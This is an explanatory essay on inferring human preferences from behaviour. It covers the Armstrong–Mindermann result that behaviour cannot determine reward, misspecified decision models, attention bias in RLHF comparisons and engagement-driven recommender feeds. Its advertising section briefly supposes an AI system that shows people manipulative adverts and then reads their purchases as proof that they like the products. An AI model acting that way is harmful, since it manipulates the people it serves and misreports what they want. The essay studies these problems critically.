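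| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | She hates declining and always does what she hates most |

The same constructions work for her whole life, if the second reward function gives 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else. An assistant that maximised the first reward would have no reason to do anything. One that maximised the second would copy her forever, and one that maximised the third would order the dessert.

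These pairs are absurd, but they are also short, for the following reason:

1. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair gives π. That takes one short instruction, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself.
2. A short instruction also turns π into each degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, it is "give 1 to the action that π picks and 0 to the others".
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

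Suppose the simplest pair that reproduces the woman's behaviour in every situation takes a program of 1,000,000 bits, and these conversions add at most 100 bits. The degenerate pairs then take at most 1,000,100 bits.

The proof depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. Program lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, one in which the conversions add no more than some small number of bits, c. The result follows from this assumption. The argument that ordinary languages satisfy it is not a proof, but it is fairly safe, since the conversions are operations such as attaching a zero, flipping a sign or looping over actions to find the highest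 number. How small c has to be is a matter of intuition, and computer scientists have never settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

### The woman who wants the opposite

A sensible account of the woman might be that she likes cake, cares more about her health, and somewhat exaggerates the harm that one slice would do. Call this pair (p, R). Now define −p as the planner that flips the sign of any reward function and then does what p would do, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

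−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

The pair (−p, −R) fits her behaviour just as well. Under this pair, she dislikes cake, wants even more to ruin her health, and reliably does the opposite of what would achieve her goals. A couple of minus signs turn either pair into the other, so in a reasonable language their complexities differ by at most c bits. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that complexity does not distinguish a reasonable reward function from its negative.

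That claim is slightly too strong, because two pairs can be close in complexity without being equal. If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, a gap of 10 bits favours the shorter pair by about 1,000 to 1. But the proof doesn't show which pair is shorter, and an assistant that picked the wrong one would pursue the opposite of what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann respond to several proposals for other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which takes about as long to run as the policy. The other two degenerate pairs also remain if a planner can read the reward function's source code, since it can then take a shortcut. Penalising only complicated rewards doesn't help, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward. Penalising only complicated planners favours the greedy one. Requiring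 the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated excludes all three pairs, but still allows one that treats the woman as indifferent at lunch and greedy at dinner.

### The step without a proof

The sensible pair might still be the simplest, in which case a search for the shortest program would find it before any of the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it isn't, but describe their arguments as mostly qualitative. To prove it, they would need a formal definition of a sensible pair, and having one would already solve most of the problem.

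There are three arguments that behaviour alone does not determine what a person wants. First, human irrationality is complex. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person has to measure all such effects. Second, people differ about what is rational. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one answer therefore requires information that the behaviour does not contain. Third, people have looked for a simple method of inferring wants from behaviour for a very long time without finding one.

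The first and third arguments are weaker than they look. An accurate account of the woman and a complete table of her behaviour are both complicated. If her choices come from something like wants and a flawed way of pursuing them, describing those two things could be the shortest way to write down the table. Physicists have also looked for a complete theory for a long time, and that is little evidence that the true theory is more complicated than it needs to be.

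The second argument is stronger. A sensible pair specifies how far each of her choices falls short of what she wants, in every situation she could meet. In the degenerate pairs, that shortfall is zero everywhere or the same at every step. If no short program can compute the real shortfalls from her policy, the sensible pair must be longer than the degenerate ones. Nobody has found such a program or proved that none exists. Even if one does exist, the pair in which she wants the opposite would still be within a few bits of the sensible pair in length.

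### Milder kinds of ambiguity

IRL researchers knew long before 2017 that behaviour doesn't determine a unique reward, but the kinds of ambiguity they had in mind matter much less. If the woman's health is worth 3 to her and the cake 2, we could equally write 30 and 20 without changing the ranking or the best thing to do for her.

A less obvious case is potential-based shaping, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives as the reason that maximum-entropy IRL identifies rewards only partially. Suppose a model adds 5 points to the woman's reward when she sits down in a restaurant and subtracts 5 when she leaves. If we ignore discounting, the total for each visit is the same as before, so none of her choices change, but someone reading the rewards could conclude that she loves sitting down.

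One further assumption can remove this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a result by van der Laan and colleagues (2026) showing that an analyst can identify the reward exactly if they know of a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. For the woman, the analyst could assume that turning down an offer is always worth 0 and measure everything else against it. This works only if the analyst already has the right decision model.

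More varied observations can resolve other ambiguities. If she has only declined a £9 chocolate tart, we can't tell whether she objects to the price or the sugar. Offering her a free tart and a £9 plate of cheese would separate the two, as long as she chooses what is best for her. Armstrong and Mindermann credit Amin and Singh with showing that observing optimal behaviour in enough different environments resolves this kind of ambiguity. But it can't resolve the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because the indifferent planner reproduces her behaviour in every environment.

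Extra observations can also make a wrong account more elaborate without correcting it. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, the AI researcher Rohin Shah gave the example of an AI system that sees someone eat cake and infers that they don't care how long they live. Filan objected that the system would also see them put on a seat belt. Shah replied that a system that assumed perfect choices would then conclude that they mind dying in violent accidents but don't mind dying of whatever cake causes. Such a system can always add another distinction to the reward function, so it never has to treat any choice as a mistake.

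### Narrow tasks

Christiano accepts that a simple error model is good enough in a sufficiently narrow domain, where people behave roughly rationally. His example is driving from A to B, which is also the domain of the largest published inverse reinforcement learning system. Similarly, a restaurant deciding how many tarts to bake can treat every refusal as a preference, and it will still bake the right number even if some refusals are mistakes.

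He didn't expect this to carry over to designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, because those decisions have consequences far outside any simple domain. How the data is used matters as much as the domain, though. The restaurant needs only a prediction. A health app that decides whether to encourage the woman to eat more or less dessert has the same data, but its designers need to know whether her refusals are mistakes.

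### Assumptions that people share

People often judge what others want, and they often agree. If a friend told us the woman secretly wants to ruin her health and keeps failing, we would think the friend was joking. But the theorem applies to human observers as much as to computers. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions, beyond simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour.

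One such assumption is that people rarely want to be ill, which almost entirely rules out the negated account of the woman. Another is that people usually do what they want when it is easy, which makes the indifferent planner unlikely. We still cannot tell whether she is exercising self-control or following a rule that she would be glad to drop. For that we need finer assumptions, and people agree less about those. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

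Shah points out in the interview with Filan that all learning from experience needs an assumption, because no amount of data rules out an invisible evil god who will turn off the sun tomorrow. If we assume that the sun will keep shining and we are wrong, we will find out tomorrow. But if we assume that the woman's refusals are self-control, none of her future refusals can prove us wrong.

Advertising raises the same issue for companies that keep logs. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an AI system that shows people manipulative adverts and infers from their purchases that they really like the products. The purchases are equally consistent with the adverts having overridden people's wants without changing them. Which account we accept depends on how rational we assume people are under pressure.

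Knowing how a person reaches a decision might help us infer what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a full house that loses only if Bob holds both of the remaining tens. Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. These reward functions are exact opposites, yet they lead to the same call. If we could read the algorithm she was running, we could see whether she was judging from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would still have to be confident that the part labelled "cards" really represented cards, and the parts of a human brain have no labels.

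### Learning the mistakes from data

Researchers have tried to learn the planner and the reward together instead of assuming which mistakes people make. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this on simulated people moving around small grids with rewards or penalties on some squares. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. There were 12 types in all, half of them noisy versions of the other half.

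The researchers used a neural network as the planner and assumed that each type plans the same way on every grid. This assumption is not enough by itself, because a perfect planner and its negated version both plan consistently. They tried two further assumptions. In one version, they trained the network on 7,000 grids with known rewards so that it learned how the person planned, then used it to infer the rewards on another 1,000. In the other, no rewards were known, but the network started as a nearly perfect planner and was adjusted from there.

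They scored each inferred reward function by planning perfectly with it and measuring how much of the maximum possible true reward the plan earned. They also tested how well the inferred planner and reward together predicted people's moves after the grid's walls had changed.

| Method | Share of possible reward, average of 12 types | Moves predicted, for the perfect planner |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the planner from grids with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
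| Start from a near-perfect planner, then learn both | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Assume noisily rational choice | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Assume perfect choice | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Learn both with neither further assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row is the paper's most useful result for anyone fitting rewards to logs, because it shows that the method that predicted behaviour best recovered almost nothing about what the simulated people wanted. Shah told Filan that the method's inferred rewards were basically arbitrary, and that optimising an arbitrary reward on these grids should earn about zero on average. A company would pick the worst of these five methods if it chose between them in the usual way, by testing their predictions on new data.

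With either assumption added, learning the mistakes worked better than assuming a fixed decision model. (The next section covers how a wrong decision model affects the inferred reward.) But the neural network only approximated planning, which reduced the reward recovered. When the simulated person planned perfectly, Shah and colleagues recovered 98% of the possible reward with an exact planning algorithm and about 87% with the network trained on known rewards. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the benefit of flexibility. This seems a little harsh on the flexible methods, since the same exact algorithm recovered only 9% when the simulated person was noisily rational.

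Each simulated person had one fixed bias. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different tasks. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* adds that earlier work on modelling people's errors treats their policy as fixed, although people are often still learning what they like. By the time of the interview, Shah no longer accepted his paper's original motivation. He was fairly confident that learning a reward function from human behaviour alone and then optimising it perfectly would not work.

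### Skipping the planner

A newer method, from *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), trains a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without an explicit planner. The network learns from examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. With 5,000 training pairs, it came close to the maximum score on the same grid benchmark for every type of simulated person.

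They also tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and move it to a target. In the demonstrations, the arm only gestured towards the target and never picked anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the target, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Robots that imitated the gestures made no progress.

The method works even when demonstrations are reliably wrong, such as when a person reaches for the mirror image of the target, because a network trained on enough labelled examples can learn to reverse a consistent error. It would also work for the woman who wants the opposite if we knew what she had wanted on a thousand other evenings, because we could then see whether she tends to get what she wants.

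But somebody has to supply those labels, and in the robot experiments the simulator did. The behaviour also has to be of the same kind in training and in use, so labelled choices of route would not support conclusions about choices of dessert. In a few situations, an experimenter nearly knows what people want. Filan mentions economists who pay participants in lottery tickets, reasoning that two tickets double the chance of winning and so are worth exactly twice as much as one. Commercial logs don't include comparable information about what people want.

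### Whether language models can supply the assumptions

Large language models are trained on a great deal of writing in which people explain one another's behaviour, so they may have learned the normative assumptions that behaviour alone does not supply. Several groups have built on this idea. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model lists possible preferences, estimates how likely the action would be under each one, and updates the probabilities of the preferences once the action is known. For the woman, it might list disliking sugar, dieting and saving money. *AutoToM* (2025) also uses a language model to propose what the person might believe and to estimate how likely an action is given particular beliefs and goals.

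Systems that use a language model to infer what a person wants don't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The model's estimate of how likely a dieter is to decline dessert serves as the planner, and its omission of "wants to ruin her health" from the list of possible goals serves as a prior over rewards. Both come from outside the dieter's behaviour, as the theorem requires.

Robotics researchers have used language models in a more limited way, to clarify what somebody asked for. *Masked IRL* (2025) combines demonstrations with spoken-style instructions on things like how close a robot should stay to a table, a laptop or a person. When the instructions were ambiguous, clarifying them first improved results on preferences absent from the training data.

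The assumptions inside a language model may or may not be correct. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) ran two tests in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*. In the first, they gave models the set of objects a person had chosen and asked them to infer what the person liked. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers, so it seems to have picked up the assumptions that people share.

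The second test used nearly 10,000 choices between gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what people would pick, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble that pays more on average. Real people's choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. When GPT-4o was asked to predict what monkeys would pick, its answers were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions about people had been.

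Psychologists had found that people overestimate how rational others are, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the models do too. An assistant that relied on such a model would probably infer too much deliberation from the woman's refusals, as her friends might. The models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may predict people's choices about gambles much better. In these tests, though, the predictions of the more capable models generally implied more rationality.

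## What goes wrong when the model of human decisions is mistaken

Any behaviour is consistent with any reward function under some decision model, so anyone who infers rewards from a log has to assume such a model. Real people won't match it exactly, so the model will be misspecified, meaning that its assumptions exclude the process that produced the data. Most IRL systems adjust only the reward to fit the data, so a mistake about how people decide becomes a mistake about what they want. Steinhardt and Evans describe how an analyst can be wrong about what a person knew, what she could have done, and what she was planning.

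### False beliefs

A model with wrong assumptions about what people know or remember can infer the wrong preferences. Suppose a man walks to a café that has already closed, then walks home. If the model assumes that he knew the opening hours, wanting coffee can't explain the trip, so it infers that he wanted a walk. Steinhardt and Evans also imagine someone taking a drug that is widely known not to work. He may believe it works, he may have picked up the wrong pill, or he may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. Similarly, a model that doesn't account for forgetting might infer that a woman who keeps losing her password likes resetting it.

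The obvious fix is to infer beliefs and preferences together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model that does this for a simulated person looking for lunch on a small map. In one episode, he takes a roundabout route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian café. Under this model, if he was fairly sure the noodle shop was open, he probably likes noodles. If he knew it was closed, his route is no evidence of whether he likes them. In the same study, 40 people explained the route, and their three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that the model rated highest.

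We can infer both people's values and how they make decisions only if something in the record separates the two, which isn't always the case. Suppose a cook tries different recipe sites and returns to the ones that seem to work for her. One site's recipes turn out well 40% of the time, but she mistakes half of its failures for successes, so it seems to her to work 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of the time. She misjudges the other sites in the same way. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that her choices have exactly the same probabilities as those of a cook who judges every result correctly and whose sites really are as good as the first cook's seem, provided that both start with the same beliefs and explore in the same way. A log of visits therefore can't distinguish the two cooks, however long it is.

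Confirmation bias is different because the distortion grows with the person's confidence. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer could tell a biased user from an unbiased one by deliberately causing a run of failures, since the unbiased user would give up. They leave open whether passive observation could ever be enough.

### Options that were never available

If an analyst wrongly believes that an option was available to a person, her not choosing it looks like a strong dislike. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she didn't notice a cheaper, duller packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

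In one study, simulated people crossed small grids with patches of lava, and a robot inferring their preferences had a wrong list of the routes each person could have taken. When the best route was on the robot's list but closed to the person, the average loss was 0.23 if the list also included all the person's real options and 2.06 if it left some out. The median loss was zero in both cases, so a few very large losses account for most of the difference.

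A model can infer the opposite of what a person values if it is wrong about which options she had. Suppose flooding leaves a driver with two routes, one taking 50 minutes and the other 60, and she takes the faster one. An analyst who doesn't know about the flood lists routes of 25, 32 and 50 minutes. The driver appears to have picked the slowest, so the model wrongly infers that she enjoys long drives. Including the 60-minute route would have weakened this inference, because her choice would no longer be the slowest on the list. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards long lists.

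Some of these mistakes cancel out. If the person would choose the same thing from either list, and the robot is as likely to have the longer list as the shorter one, the expected loss is zero. Others are easy to catch, because a person who takes a route that isn't on the list proves that the list is incomplete. The drivers who passed through the gate in Nottingham gave Google a similar warning.

### Nine days to write a paper

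Mistakes about planning are harder to spot. Steinhardt and Evans imagine that Alice has nine days to complete a task, such as writing a paper. The tedium of the work counts as −1 for her, and the work later brings a reward, R. Each day of delay reduces R slightly, and after the ninth day she can't get it. She does nothing for eight days and completes the task on the ninth.

No perfectly rational person would do this. If R is comfortably above 1 she should write the paper on day one, and if it is below 1 she should never write it. A noisily rational model can explain the record, but badly. Take β = 5 and compare two possibilities, that the paper is worth 3.6 to Alice and that it is worth nothing:

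- **Worth 3.6.** Putting it off for a day costs almost nothing, because she will very probably do it later. The model therefore gives her about an even chance of working each morning. The chance of six idle days in a row is 1 in 64.
- **Worth nothing.** She waits with a probability of about 99% each morning, so the chance of six idle days is about 95%.

After six days, the evidence favours "she doesn't care" by about 60 to 1, and after eight days by about 240 to 1. Then Alice writes the paper, which someone who doesn't care would do less than 1% of the time, and the odds fall below 2 to 1.

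Steinhardt and Evans ran a fuller version in which the amount of noise was also unknown. Six days in, their model had wrongly concluded, with high confidence, that the paper was worth less to Alice than the work it required. When she finished it on the last day, the model attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of R returned to roughly where it had started.

Their second model also allowed hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of anything d days away by 1/(1 + kd). Under this rule, a day's delay matters a great deal now and very little a month from now. With k = 1, R = 3.6 and a reward that arrives two days after the work, Alice's plans look like this to her on any morning before the last:

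| Plan | Tedium, as felt now | Reward, as felt now | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write it today | −1 | 3.6 / 3 = 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Write it tomorrow | −1 / 2 = −0.5 | 3.6 / 4 = 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Never write it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alice keeps putting off the paper because writing it tomorrow always looks better than writing it today. On the ninth day she can no longer delay, and she writes it because that still looks better than giving up. With these numbers, any R between 3 and 6 produces the same behaviour, so Alice may care about the paper several times as much as she hates the work. The model that allowed for this kind of procrastination never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the paper.

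The table assumes that Alice is naive, meaning that she expects to keep to her plan. A sophisticated discounter foresees that she would be tempted to abandon her plan and acts to avoid the temptation. Evans and colleagues modelled both kinds. In one test, a person chose a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once, and on the way to the café he took a long detour that kept him away from the donuts. A model without temptation infers that he prefers donuts. Their model treated the detour as a precaution and gave a 59% chance that he preferred the café. Of 50 people shown the same episodes, 54% thought he preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so people may have been evenly split.

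Allowing for discounting doesn't settle Alice's case, though. In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2021) study people who give everything after today an extra discount, and whose net benefit from doing a task varies randomly from day to day. They prove that if completion becomes steadily more likely as the deadline approaches, any degree of impatience fits the data, given a suitable distribution of benefits. Steinhardt and Evans avoided this ambiguity partly by fixing the disutility of the work at 1, but a real log doesn't record this value.

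### Ninety-nine dull days

Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a model with the right goal could easily do worse. If it wrongly predicted that she would take two days off, it would be right on only 98 days. An analyst who picked the model with the best predictions would then pick the one with the wrong reward.

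The difference shows up when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears on day 50, the model in which she enjoys the task predicts that she will ignore it. Researchers can't detect the mistake from a log in which no shortcut was available.

Real behaviour is richer than this example. Someone studying for an exam works differently from someone who reads textbooks for fun, and a model that understood her aim should predict those details better. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable but warn that knowing more about a mechanism doesn't guarantee better predictions. Linguists believed that sentences have a tree structure, yet models built around trees predicted the next word less well than models that treated text as a simple sequence. Inferring rewards may not follow the same pattern, but Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to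 the reward, which here would be those about day 100.

### Differences that people fail to notice

People who compare two long chatbot answers may miss the difference that matters most. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, represents this with a formula for the log odds of choosing the first answer over the second:

log odds = η + β·Δ.

Δ is how much better the person would judge the first answer to be after taking in everything relevant. β measures how much of that difference she notices, which can vary between comparisons. η is a default pull towards one answer because of its position, length or format. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which η is zero and β is the same for every pair.

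A log shows only the total. Say that 62% of users choose a fluent answer over a plain one, which is a log odds of 0.5. Two opposite accounts of what they want fit equally well:

| What users would prefer on careful reading | η | β | Δ | Log odds | Share choosing the fluent answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fluent answer | 0 | 0.5 | +1 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 62% |
| The plain answer | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 62% |

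Xing proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the recorded probabilities exactly, so collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't help.

If we assume that there are no defaults, we can infer which option people prefer, but not by how much. A difference of 0.1 that people see clearly (β = 5) and a difference of 10 that they barely notice (β = 0.05) both give a log odds of 0.5. A reward model treats both differences as slight, even though the second might reflect a dangerous error in a medical answer.

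Uneven attention can also lead to the wrong ranking. Suppose three answers, A, B and C, have true values of 2, 1 and 0. People barely notice A's advantages, so they choose it only 52.5% of the time against either B or C. They see B's advantage over C clearly and choose B 62% of the time. The majority is right about every pair. But if each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, which ranks B first because it won the one comparison that people could judge easily.

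A test can detect this kind of failure. If one score per answer explains the choices, the log odds around any loop must add up to zero. Here, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5. Xing ran the test on 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different AI models. Loops that no set of scores could fit accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, against 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). Inattention is only one possible cause, because combining votes from many people and many questions can also create loops. The evidence was also weaker (p = 0.06) when ties counted as half a win for each side.

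Passing the test would prove little, because a consistent preference for short answers adds the same bonus to every short answer's score. The loops still add up to zero, and the reward model treats brevity as quality.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes changing β wherever a judgement looks biased, instead of using one value throughout. This improved the learned rewards even when bias was detected imperfectly. The paper acknowledges that letting a language model override people's explicit choices risks paternalism.

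### How much a small error matters

No decision model will be exactly right, so it matters a great deal whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that the resulting error can be small or large.

Hong and colleagues prove that a small error in the model of human decisions can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any data set, and any limit on the model's error, there is a possible person for whom the model stays within that limit but the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. Suppose a log contains one action, in which a woman turned a heating dial to maximum. A noisily rational model infers that she likes heat. In fact she likes the cold, but has a compulsion to choose that exact setting. If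 the compulsion covers a narrow enough range of the dial, her policy as a whole is almost identical to the one the model predicts for someone who likes the cold, but the inferred reward is still at the wrong end of the scale.

They consider this unlikely in practice, because the compulsion has to fall exactly on the recorded actions. The proof also requires a continuous range of actions, so it doesn't apply directly to a log of clicks, where a quirk about one of two buttons can't be made arbitrarily narrow.

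Their positive result limits the error under two conditions:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D.

Here θ* is the true reward, θ̃ is the inferred one, and D is the model's error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from real ones, averaged here over the situations the person gets into. If the model predicts that drivers will take the river road 53% of the time and they really take it 60% of the time, D is about 0.01. With c = 0.2, the squared error in the scenery bonus is then at most 0.1 on average, so the bonus is typically off by no more than about 0.3. Halving D halves the limit on the squared error.

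The first condition is that a single reward best explains the person's behaviour. The second, strong log-concavity, applies to both the real policy and the assumed one. Roughly, it requires that an action that has become less attractive as a reward rises doesn't become attractive again as the reward rises further. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. Hong and colleagues found that even a nine-square grid can violate this condition. In their grid, moving up is the best action when the reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

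The constant c measures how strongly the condition holds, and it can be very small. For a choice between two roads, c can't exceed p(1 − p) for any probability p that the rewards under consideration could produce. This limit is 0.24 when p is 60% but about 0.01 when p is 99%. With c = 0.01, the same model error allows the scenery bonus to be off by 1.4.

Hong and colleagues also derive upper limits on D itself for particular biases, such as short-sightedness, but these limits are loose. With five actions, a maximum reward of 3 and a person whose discount factor is 0.97 instead of the assumed 0.98, the upper limit is 500.

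Their experiments are more encouraging than that number. In simulated grids and a game called Lunar Lander, small errors in the decision model came with small errors in the inferred reward. Ten people also played the game, and tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. As the researchers made their model more like the players, they inferred the landing pad's position more accurately. But this test had only one unknown number, and the researchers combined all ten players into a single policy before inferring anything.

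Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic. They object to measuring error by the distance between two sets of reward numbers, because doubling every reward can change the numbers a lot without changing any decision, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but lead to opposite decisions. They instead use a distance that is zero only when two rewards rank all policies identically. By that measure, any error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities, however small, can leave the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. A wrong value of β does no harm, as long as the true β is the same for every choice.

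The cause is potential-based shaping, the kind of bonus that a person gains on entering a restaurant and loses on leaving. With discounting, a bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) has no effect on behaviour, where γ is the person's discount factor and Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state. If the person's γ is 0.98 and the analyst assumes 0.97, the bonus no longer cancels, and 0.01 × Φ(s′) is left over. If Φ(s′) is 1,000, the leftover is 10 points, which the person's behaviour would never reveal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches the same conclusion and notes that researchers usually choose γ somewhat arbitrarily.

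The two groups disagree less than it seems. Skalse and Abate's pessimistic result allows the true reward to be any function, including one with very large hidden bonuses. They accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward is still among them. If drivers care only about minutes and scenery, the optimistic result is the better guide, but the more flexible the reward model is, the more seriously we should take the pessimistic one.

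### What a log can check

Hong and colleagues' first condition is that a single reward fits best. An analyst can partly test this by looking for other rewards that fit the log equally well. The log of the commuter who always takes the river road fails the test because it gives no finite estimate. A log from a city where every scenic road is equally slow also fails, because no trip separates the effect of the scenery from that of the extra minutes. The test is only partial because it assumes that the decision model is right, whereas the condition concerns how the person really decides.

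An analyst can easily check log-concavity for the assumed model because its formula is known. For real people, the condition concerns how they would act if they wanted different things, but a log only records how they acted given what they did want. An experimenter could test part of the condition by varying what people are paid.

The model's error, D, is the hardest quantity to check. The formula uses the error at the true reward, which nobody knows, whereas the log gives the error at the fitted reward, which can be very different. In the example where 60 of 100 drivers take the river road, adjusting the scenery bonus will make a noisily rational model predict exactly 60%, even if half the drivers are choosing out of habit, so a good fit is no evidence that D is small.

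If a log spans a change, such as a new bridge or a toll, the analyst can run a harder test by fitting the reward to the trips before the change and predicting the trips after it. This would expose the model that treats dull work as pleasure, but not every mistaken model. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. A model in which he values smoking would predict his behaviour correctly in many changed circumstances, yet he might still wish that he could stop.

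## When people choose what they say they do not want

Many social media users have a mild version of Bob's problem. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) notes that they report spending more time on social media than they would prefer. The platforms' logs record how much time they spent, but not that they wanted to spend less.

Recommender systems, which pick the posts, videos or products that each person sees, learn mostly from behavioural logs. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). This treats engagement as a revealed preference, on the assumption that people who linger on a post want more posts like it. The main alternative is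 to use stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked. Either can differ from what a person would endorse on reflection.

### The two-process model

A party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps may love crisps, or he may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl, so the host cannot tell from his eating alone whether to refill it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model of a platform that sincerely tries to make its users happy but can only see what they do. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading users, not from greed.

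The user goes through a feed one item at a time, and an impulsive process and a reflective process share control of what she does. If an item appeals to the impulsive process, she moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective process decides whether to continue. It also decides whether to open the app at all. Unlike Alice, who kept expecting to write her paper tomorrow, this user correctly predicts how she will behave.

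The model has four numbers:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective process while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do in the time that one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective process still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive process. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

On average, the reflective process gets what it came for after 1/(1 − q) items, and gains v − W from each. The impulsive process then keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items, which bring her nothing and cost W each. In total:

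items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second total is negative, she stays away, and both totals are zero.

Suppose a woman reads a feed in the evening instead of a novel. Each post is worth 2 to her while she is interested, and the novel would be worth 1 in the same time. At first, q is 0.9 and nothing in the feed is moreish. The platform then tries several changes:

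| Feed | q | p | Posts per visit | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Posts that hold her interest for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| More moreish posts | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| Even more moreish posts | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish again | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these feeds lengthen her visits from 10 posts to 14, but one makes her better off by 4 and the other worse off by 4. Platforms usually evaluate a change with an A/B test, in which they show two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compare what the users do. If the test measured only visit length, the platform would adopt either change.

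In the last row, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with a value of exactly zero. The platform would see engagement rise steadily until she suddenly deleted the app.

Moreishness can also help her. Suppose moreish posts are also more enjoyable, so that v = 2 + p. She then gains the most, nearly 15, when p is about 0.68 and she reads about 12 posts. Engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.95, when she reads about 30 posts and gains nothing. A platform that increased engagement would therefore help her until p reached about 0.68 and harm her after that, but it could not tell from the length of her visits when the harm began.

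Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the reflective process's preferences as the user's actual ones. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and someone who thinks an idle evening needs no justification could reject it.

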